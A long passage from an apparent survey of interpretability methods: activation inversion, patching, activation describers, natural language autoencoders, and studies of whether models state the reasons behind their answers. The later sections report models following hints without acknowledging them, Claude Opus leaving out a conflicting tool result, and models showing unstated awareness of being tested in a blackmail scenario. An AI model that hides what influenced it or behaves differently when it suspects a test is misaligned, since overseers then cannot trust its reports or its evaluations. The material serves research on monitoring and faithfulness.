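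Luo and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that neural networks are continuous, so the later layers treat nearby activations as equivalent. Continuity guarantees this only for activations that are close enough, and how close they must be depends on the later layers' weights. In the example with the term $100 \cdot 0.001c$, a distance of 0.028 was too large.

A generator can also aim for the best match instead of a varied sample. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) trains one for Qwen3.6-27B by reinforcement learning. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the target and the activations that Qwen computes on the generated text. With the average activation subtracted from both, one generated text reached a similarity of 0.80 and the best of 64 reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the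 best match in 10 million tokens of existing text. Anyone with the model can check the similarity by running the text through it once. But the generated texts are less varied than examples from a corpus, which is a drawback here because finding out what the activation doesn't distinguish takes many different texts.

### Mapping an activation to the input embeddings

Shu objects to any search for other inputs because many inputs can match a target within some tolerance, so the result depends on how the search chooses among them. Shu's method instead keeps the original input and traces the activation back through the computation that produced it. This gives a vector at each token position, in the same space as the token embeddings. Shu does not try to turn these vectors into words.

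Backpropagation follows the right connections, but it carries sensitivities, not estimates of the earlier activations. Suppose a layer doubles a number $x$. Sending its output $2x$ back through the layer doubles it again to $4x$, so recovering $x$ requires dividing by 4. Shu fits matrices that make such corrections at several points in the network. Because one matrix can't suit every input, the method then passes the estimate forward through the same part of the network, compares the result with what it should be, and uses another fitted matrix to reduce the error.

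In August 2026, Shu tested this on GPT-2 small with texts of 16 tokens. The target was the output of the attention block in layer 6 at the last position. Shu measured each position's share of the result by the squared length of its vector, which the paper calls inverse energy:

$$E_i = \frac{\lVert \hat e_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} \lVert \hat e_j \rVert^2}$$

In the main test, each of 72 texts ended in an ambiguous word such as "bank" or "bat", and three to five earlier words pointed to one of its meanings. If the activation reflects the meaning in context, these cue words should get a large share.

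| Signal | Last word | Cue words | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation only | 0.511 | 0.259 | about 0.08 |
| With both corrections | 0.169 | 0.350 | 0.160 |

(The 0.08 follows from the other reported differences.) The corrections moved much of the energy from the last word to the rest of the text. Both the cue words and random positions gained energy, and the gap between them grew by only 0.012, which was not distinguishable from zero. The uncorrected signal therefore picked out the cue words about as well as the corrected one by this measure. Shu chose layer 6 because it had the largest gap of the six layers tested, and the confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

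A test of number agreement gave a clearer improvement. In 80 texts built from 20 templates, a noun of the opposite number stood nearer to the verb than the subject did, as "Impressionists" does in "A report about the Impressionists". Backpropagation alone put more energy on the misleading noun than on the position that matters for agreement. With both corrections, the position that matters got more energy than the misleading noun, by 0.030 for grammatical texts and 0.024 for ungrammatical ones. The method did even better on this test with only the first correction.

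As a control, Shu took the activation from one text and traced it back through the computation of another. The outcome was more similar to the second text's own result (cosine 0.496) than to the first's (0.189). Shu regards this dependence on the source text as part of the method's purpose. It also means that the energy profile depends on the route by which the model computed the activation, as well as on the activation's contents.

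### From presence to use

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, one has to change it and observe the output. A common method is activation patching, which runs the model on one input while replacing an activation with one from another input. In the three-number example, replacing $h$ with the activation from "Reports about the Impressionists" lowers the logit difference from 2 to −2, so the model uses the subject's number. If we use the activation from "A report about the weather" instead, the logit difference stays at 2, so the topic doesn't affect this choice of verb. The topic might still affect a different target, such as a later noun.

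Copying in activations from other members of the preimage set helps check the threshold. If the output changes a lot, the set contains inputs that the later layers process differently.

Huang and colleagues used patching to test their account of the counting model. They changed one letter before the bar so that the correct count changed, then copied the resulting head outputs into the original run. Patching the first-layer head at the letter after the bar accounted for nearly all of the effect on the logits, and then patching the second-layer head at the colon added almost nothing. When they patched the second-layer head first, it accounted for the effect and the first-layer head added nothing. One would expect both results if the count passes from the first-layer head to the second-layer head and affects the answer only by that route.

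However, patching tests only the differences between the two inputs. Single-letter changes kept the length constant, so they could not reveal that the model combines this count with cues from token positions. Huang and colleagues found this when they used contrasting strings that could also differ in length.

In the addition model, the heads whose samples shared the hundreds digits mattered when those digits were changed, and the head whose samples shared the tens digits mattered when the tens digits were changed. The samples showed what a head contained, and patching confirmed that the head affected the first digit of the answer.

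Shu also ran a less specific intervention on 64 other texts, ranking the 768 numbers in the layer-6 attention output by their estimated contribution to the gap between the two highest logits. Removing the top 32 reduced the gap by an average of 0.567, while removing 32 random ones had almost no effect. The selected numbers therefore influence the prediction, but this doesn't show that information from the cue words is responsible, since the texts were different and the intervention removed everything those numbers encoded. A more direct test would change a cue from "river" to "money" in a sentence about a bank, copy only the resulting layer-6 activation into the model's run on the original sentence, and check whether the predicted next word changes to fit the new meaning.

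Even then, a result of zero would not prove that the model doesn't use the information, because another part of the network may hold a copy. In the addition model, three heads carry the hundreds digits, so patching one may change little while patching all three changes the answer. Leave-one-out has the same problem with "good" and "great", and the remedy is again to change several things at once.

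## Can an activation be translated into a description?

A sample from a preimage set is a list of texts, such as "A study about the Impressionists" and "A book about the Impressionists", and the reader has to work out what they share. A description would state this directly, in a form such as "singular subject, text about art". Describing an activation, like inverting it, produces text, but the text is a claim about the activation rather than a candidate for the original input.

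A description of an activation is harder to check than a candidate input, which anyone with the model can run through it to compare the activations. Running the model on the words "singular subject" only gives the activation for those two words, which may be very different from the activation they describe.

### Asking a language model about an activation

Patchscopes uses a language model as the describer, without extra training. It takes one activation from the target model, then runs the describer on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", replacing the activation at a chosen position with the one from the target. If that activation encodes Paris, the describer may continue with "Paris". When the target and the describer are different models, the method first requires fitting a map between their activation spaces.

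Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" The training examples need known answers, so researchers use properties they can read off the text, such as whether an instruction earlier in a conversation told the model to talk about quantum mechanics.

A describer might output "French painting" for an activation from the prompt "A report about the Impressionists". The target model may have represented French painting, or the describer may have recovered only the word "Impressionists" from the activation and added the link to French painting from its own training. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last-token activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so the second possibility is hard to rule out.

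*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared describers with a model that received the original text and the question but no activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table shows the average share of correct answers when the same model was both target and describer. LIT, like an activation oracle, is a describer trained to answer questions.

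| What the describer receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Activations at all positions (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though its answer counted as correct if it appeared after inserting the activation at any layer. Li and colleagues also trained an inverter to recover the text from the activations, and gave only the recovered text to an ordinary model. On most of the six tasks, this did about as well as LIT. In a further experiment, they made the describer's knowledge differ from the target's. The describer often answered from its own knowledge, including facts the target didn't have.

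These results show that when the text alone is enough to answer a question, a describer's correct answer is weak evidence that it reports what the target model represents. They don't prove that describers never do so.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that checks each description by turning it back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how two models are trained together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

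The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of that token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads only the description and returns an estimate $R(z)$ of the original activation $h$. Training minimises the average squared error

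$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. NLAs scale all activations to length 1, so for an estimate of the same length, a squared error of 0.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.925.

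The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output consists of discrete words and no gradient passes through them. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and each description's reward is its negative reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

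If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, it writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the target model.

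The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates.

A description can score well on squared error and FVE without being readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keep the text readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from their values after the warm start, so an unusual string of tokens is worth using only if it greatly improves the reconstruction.

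An NLA doesn't need labelled answers, and its users don't have to think of the right question. The wording of a question can also bias the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

The main practical drawback is the amount of compute required. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

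### How much of a description is true?

A readable description could still contain a hidden code. The verbalizer might write "large" for singular subjects and "big" for plural ones, and the reconstructor could learn to use the difference. A paraphrase would destroy such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Compressing them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected, since this removes information.

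Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same for an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The study measured how far a paraphrase shifted the reconstruction, as a percentage of the shift caused by substituting a description from another conversation. The median paraphrase caused a shift of 2.1%, while shuffling the words caused one of 15.2%. However, 5% of the paraphrases caused shifts of more than 25%, and reading them didn't reveal why. The pair therefore mostly uses ordinary word meanings, with some exceptions that a human reader can't spot.

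NLA descriptions are often false. In one of the poems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the descriptions referred to an earlier line that didn't exist. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and compare each with the input text. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

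Claims that appeared at several neighbouring token positions were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single details. This advice is based on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The error rate for claims about the model's processing is unknown.

The reconstructor gives only a weak signal of whether a claim in a description is true. Removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

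The verbalizer might also recover part of the input and describe that. Descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, although they are too short to reproduce a long one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the verbalizer with no input to recover. They combined activations from different words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the verbalizer describe the result. When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy (here "queen") across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

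Even in analogies where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the answer, the combined activation led to it 77% to 82% of the time. Associations such as "woman" already suggesting "queen" therefore don't fully explain the results, and the text follows changes in the activation quite closely. The results were weaker at later positions, especially for the three smaller models.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

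Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description corresponds to something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

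The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$, so that any error common to both reconstructions cancelled out. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

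With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At this strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

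The added vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely in any context. A second experiment reduces this concern. The prompt asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, odd answers became more common, even though the edit added no odd numbers to the text. But the setup was fragile, and the model's original behaviour apparently didn't replicate on Anthropic's public service.

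### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation. Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this doesn't make the description true. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises its role. In their example, a description first lists words such as "sorry" that go with an activation, then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

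The three-number activation from the agreement example makes this easy to check. For "A report about the Impressionists" it was $h = (1, 1, 0.012)$, where the numbers stand for a singular subject, a text about art and the particular noun. Only the first number affected the choice between "has" and "have". A reconstructor that learned to turn descriptions into such vectors might give these results, without rescaling the vectors:

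| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, about art | (1, 1, 0) | 0.0001 | yes |
| The same, and the subject decides the verb | (1, 1, 0) | 0.0001 | yes |
| The same, and the topic decides the verb | (1, 1, 0) | 0.0001 | no |
| Plural subject, about art | (−1, 1, 0) | 4.0001 | no |

The error reveals the false claim about what the activation contains (last row), but not the one about how later layers use it (third row), because that use isn't part of the vector. Omitting the noun also barely increases the error, even if a later layer depends on it.

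The original paper similarly concedes that nothing in the training objective requires the description to be related in meaning to the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a property of individual claims, and a good overall reconstruction doesn't establish that each claim is faithful.

In the rhyme example, Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words moved the reconstruction and that the new direction changed the poem. But they point out that the evidence about the activation's role came from changing the model and observing the output, not from the reconstruction score. They suggest making this kind of test routine. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim should count as unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes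 as it should if the claim is true. Both of the table's claims about what decides the verb would count as unverified.

### Training on false descriptions

Reconstruction might still favour true descriptions in practice, if they are the easiest way to convey an activation. Researchers tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with different warm starts. For one warm start, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. In its description of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude traced the craft to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

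The researchers then applied the usual reinforcement learning and had a Claude model judge how many of the claims fitted the text:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Claims that fit the text, after warm start | Claims that fit the text, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Even with the ordinary warm start, the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds while the reconstruction improved. For the Claude models, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

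One likely reason for the high FVE is that Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. That word seems to matter a great deal, because an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn which kind of text each kind of false claim goes with.

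Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify the activation, whereas a false statement can still help.

These experiments were small, using a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model. The ordinary NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61. This is a reason not to use the FVE to judge whether one NLA is more truthful than another.

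### True descriptions against close rivals

Denamganaï's study, also from October 2026, measured the gap between identification and truth by using the reconstructor as a judge. Given several candidate descriptions of an activation, the judge selects the one whose reconstruction has the highest cosine similarity to the real activation. This should be easier than the task a human reader faces, because the reader never sees the activation.

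The judge first chose between the verbalizer's own description and descriptions of other conversations, and was right in all 320 comparisons. It then chose between the correct description and a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in a description that made nine claims. It preferred the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

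The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction from the original description was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Making one claim false while keeping nearly the same words increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The 60.2% depends on Denamganaï's stated assumption that the verbalizer's original description is true. NLAs make many false claims, so some comparisons were probably between two false claims, and no judge could do better than chance on those. If half the original claims were false and the judge picked the true version 70% of the time when there was one, the overall result would be 60%. The study is also limited to one NLA, one token position per conversation, and claims checkable against the conversation. Denamganaï suggests adding rival descriptions to the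 training, so that it favors descriptions that rule them out.

### Tests with known answers

The objection concerns what the score guarantees, but descriptions can be informative without a guarantee. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) compared descriptions with independently known facts. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. The paper used three attributes that affect how people write: the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of the writer of an English essay.

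They asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute using 32 phrasings of the question. The model received either the document or only the NLA's descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations from it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing, so differences in wording can't easily explain the result.

It is less clear where the extra information came from. Qwen3-8B's activations may have represented the attributes even though the model didn't report them when prompted. But the verbalizer may also have recovered features of the writing and inferred the attributes from them, which it could have learned to do from Claude's summaries during the warm start. The text did contain the information, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen from the document alone. The test therefore supports using descriptions to find information that a small model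 doesn't report. To run a similar test on a model as capable as Opus 4.8, researchers would need attributes that it can't already report from the text.

The good result also fits the earlier finding that themes are more reliable than details. A book's historical period affects its wording on every page, so descriptions of several activations offer several chances to detect it, but the word "trademark" may matter at only a few positions.

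Answers did not always improve with reconstruction. Every score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps, but the scores for historical period and for naming the technique behind a maths answer then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced useful information with details that helped more with reconstruction. This result is direct evidence for the objection, and it comes from researchers who consider NLAs useful.

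For 50 extra training steps, they also rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, with a language model as the judge. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false.

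The truth reward works only for claims a judge can check against the text. Another test, which came closer to the model's reasons, was about whether a misleading mark next to a wrong option had caused Qwen3-8B to choose it. The researchers could check this by removing the mark and rerunning the model. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark.

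## Can these methods reveal reasons that a model does not state?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". This one-word output doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

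A token heatmap can fit both as well. Suppose the target score for "Austin" depends only on whether "Dallas" and "capital" are in the prompt:

| Words present | Neither | "Dallas" | "capital" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 2.5 for "Dallas" and 3.5 for "capital". One model could produce the four output scores behind these values from a stored list of cities and answers, and another could produce them by first identifying Texas as the state. Any method that uses only the outputs gives both models the same attributions. If the models also agree at every point between the embeddings, integrated gradients must give them equal attributions too, because implementation invariance is one of its axioms. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt doesn't help distinguish the models either, because both could answer "Sacramento".

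### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the inner step by training a replacement model that imitates Haiku's feed-forward blocks. It has 30 million components, many of which become active only for a recognisable topic, such as Texas. They then graphed how the active components influence one another and the output. For the Dallas prompt, one path followed the inference from the Dallas components through the Texas components to "Austin", with further input from components for "capital". Another path was the shortcut, which ran directly from the Dallas components to "Austin".

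The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas components, the Texas components weakened, the components that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. In the most direct test, they kept the same prompt, suppressed the Texas components and activated the California components from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step and did not only look up "Dallas".

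The swap shows that a state between the prompt and the answer can determine which capital Haiku names, but not how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer, "Austin". Šekrst and Geld treat the experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, but caution that the altered components belong to the replacement model, even though Haiku itself produces the new answer. The method is also hard to apply widely, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

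### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers worry less about unstated steps like the one through Texas than about unstated influences that a user would want to know about. They often study these influences by adding a hint to the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often follow such a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

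Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, picked one of the other options at random, and added a hint for it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. For every combination of model, dataset and hint type, at least 80% of the chains of thought in these cases didn't mention the hint. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option, almost no chain of thought mentioned it.

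Many newer models write a long thinking text and then a separate answer, and what a reader learns depends on which of the two they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
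| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap, with the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of answers. Both studies searched for keywords, which can appear in a text that never acknowledges that the hint mattered. For example, a model may mention the professor only to note at the end that its answer matches the professor's.

### What removing the hint establishes

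Suppose a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. Apart from sampling error, at most 20 of those 50 answers would have occurred anyway, so at least 30 depended on the hint, whether or not the chains of thought mention it. The comparison doesn't show which answers depended on the hint, or how the hint worked. The model may have deferred to the professor, or it may have examined option B first because of the hint and then found an argument that would have led to B without any professor.

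In the second case, the written argument contributed to the answer, and the chain only leaves out why the model started with B, so Zaman and Srivastava separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. One can test for this by giving the model the prompt without the hint, followed by the chain it wrote when it had the hint. If the model still answers B, the chain carries the hint's influence even though the hint does not appear in it. They found that such chains carry part of the hint's effect.

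They also sampled many chains per question, expecting at least one to mention the hint if the explanations were merely incomplete. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it, but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For the other hints, sampling more chains hardly raised the probability. The 0.9 result is weaker support than it looks, because 16 chains would reach it if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, and a user normally reads only one chain.

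Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, regard reasoning tokens as working memory for the next step, not as a report on the last one, which is a reason to expect the tokens to omit things. For example, the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. A model that has written these down can calculate the next one, 42, without writing down the rule. It has even less need to write down a hint, because the hint stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at every step.

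Asking a model does not reliably reveal its unstated reasons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) added "Hint: A" to questions chosen so that the hint changed about half of the answers. The untrained Qwen model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models also tend not to disclose a reason that researchers have inserted into their thinking text. One such insertion was an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

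### Can attribution find the hint?

One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples shows how the choice of target can hide a hint. Haiku had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had worked it out and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which gives 4. The true value is about 0.755. In the graph, Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the components for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning ended at those instead.

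If we explain only the final "4" and keep the chain as written, the user's suggestion will probably get a low score, just as "3 boxes of 4" did in the pen problem. To detect the suggestion's influence, we have to explain the "8" in "0.8" or trace the influence back through the chain. Even then, the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed.

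Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of attribution on unacknowledged hints in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two models stories about moral conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Half the prompts included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The added sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion 4 times and DeepSeek 113 times, though the true numbers may be higher.

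Im and colleagues then kept each response fixed and ran it after both versions of the prompt. The differences between the two sets of next-token distributions are the effect of the suggestion on that text. They trained a small network to reproduce this effect by adding a vector to the activation at each position, and used integrated gradients to divide the improvement among the positions. To check the scores, they removed single edits and measured the damage:

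| Rank correlation with the damage (median) | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The scores were thus better than the size of the edit at identifying which edits mattered. But each correlation used only ten edits, and Im and colleagues had picked five of them for their high scores, which makes a clear correlation more likely.

Many of the highest scores were at line breaks, indentation, punctuation and the words of the question. To test these positions without the added network, Im and colleagues copied the models' own activations at those positions from one version of the prompt to the other. This reproduced 16.2% of the suggestion's effect for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, clearly more than copying the same number of random positions. It also changed the wording. In one example, copying activations from the prompt without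 the suggestion made Gemma more likely to say that an apology made the author feel "guilt" instead of "suspicious".

These experiments show that attribution can help trace a known hint, but they don't test whether someone could discover an unknown one, since the researchers wrote the suggestion themselves and needed both versions of every prompt. A user who saw a high score on an indentation would not know that the activation there carried an opinion from the prompt. Removing whole sentences from the prompt seems more promising for finding unknown hints, and ContextCite has already used this approach to find text planted by attackers.

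Classifiers trained on activations can also detect when a hint is influencing the model's answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), such classifiers did about as well before the model had written any reasoning as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it, and they did better than GPT-5-nano once the reasoning was complete. It is still unclear what information these classifiers use, and whether that information affects the model's choice.

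### A rigged tool and a reward for even numbers

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn activations into descriptions, and researchers can use them without first suspecting a particular hint. The descriptions contain many false claims, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence when they used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6.

In the first case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but it also told Opus to report results accurately.

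According to the NLA descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that number when it answered. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which "ends with 91" components already active on the problem influenced the answer more than an "ends in 92" component on the tool's output. This supports the NLA descriptions of where the number came from. A further test would be to replace the early "91" with another ending, as in the Texas experiment, and check whether the reported answer changes.

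The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. But the activation may represent only that two numbers differ, and the NLA may have added the word "deception". The graph can't distinguish between these readings because it traces the source of 491, not the reason Opus left out 492.

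The second case is the earlier request for an odd number, with a formula in the prompt that rewards even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Removing the formula therefore shows, without an NLA, that the formula affected the answer.

The descriptions also stated that the model knew about the reward, suspected an alignment test and had not yet decided between odd and even. The edit from "reward" to "penalty", described earlier, tests the claim about the reward. It made odd answers more common than a random vector did, and all answers were still numbers.

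Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a latent belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The altered state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment supports the claim that something about the reward affected the choice, but it doesn't test the suspicion of an alignment test, which the edit left unchanged. The setup is also fragile, which is another reason for caution.

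### Unstated awareness of being tested

The third case matters most for safety testing, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could behave differently in real use. In one test, Opus learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus declined to do so in one transcript and never wrote that the scenario might be a test, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

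To measure this on a larger scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

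The percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If the method wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, with independent errors, those errors alone would flag about 5% of transcripts. At one token in 100, they would flag 39%. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus explicitly stated its awareness, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long response.

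No label says what Opus really believed in any transcript, so the researchers changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely:

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 of 16 tests; in 7 of these 10, Opus never mentioned being tested |
| Add or subtract a vector for "this is a test" | The measure rose or fell as expected in all six tests |
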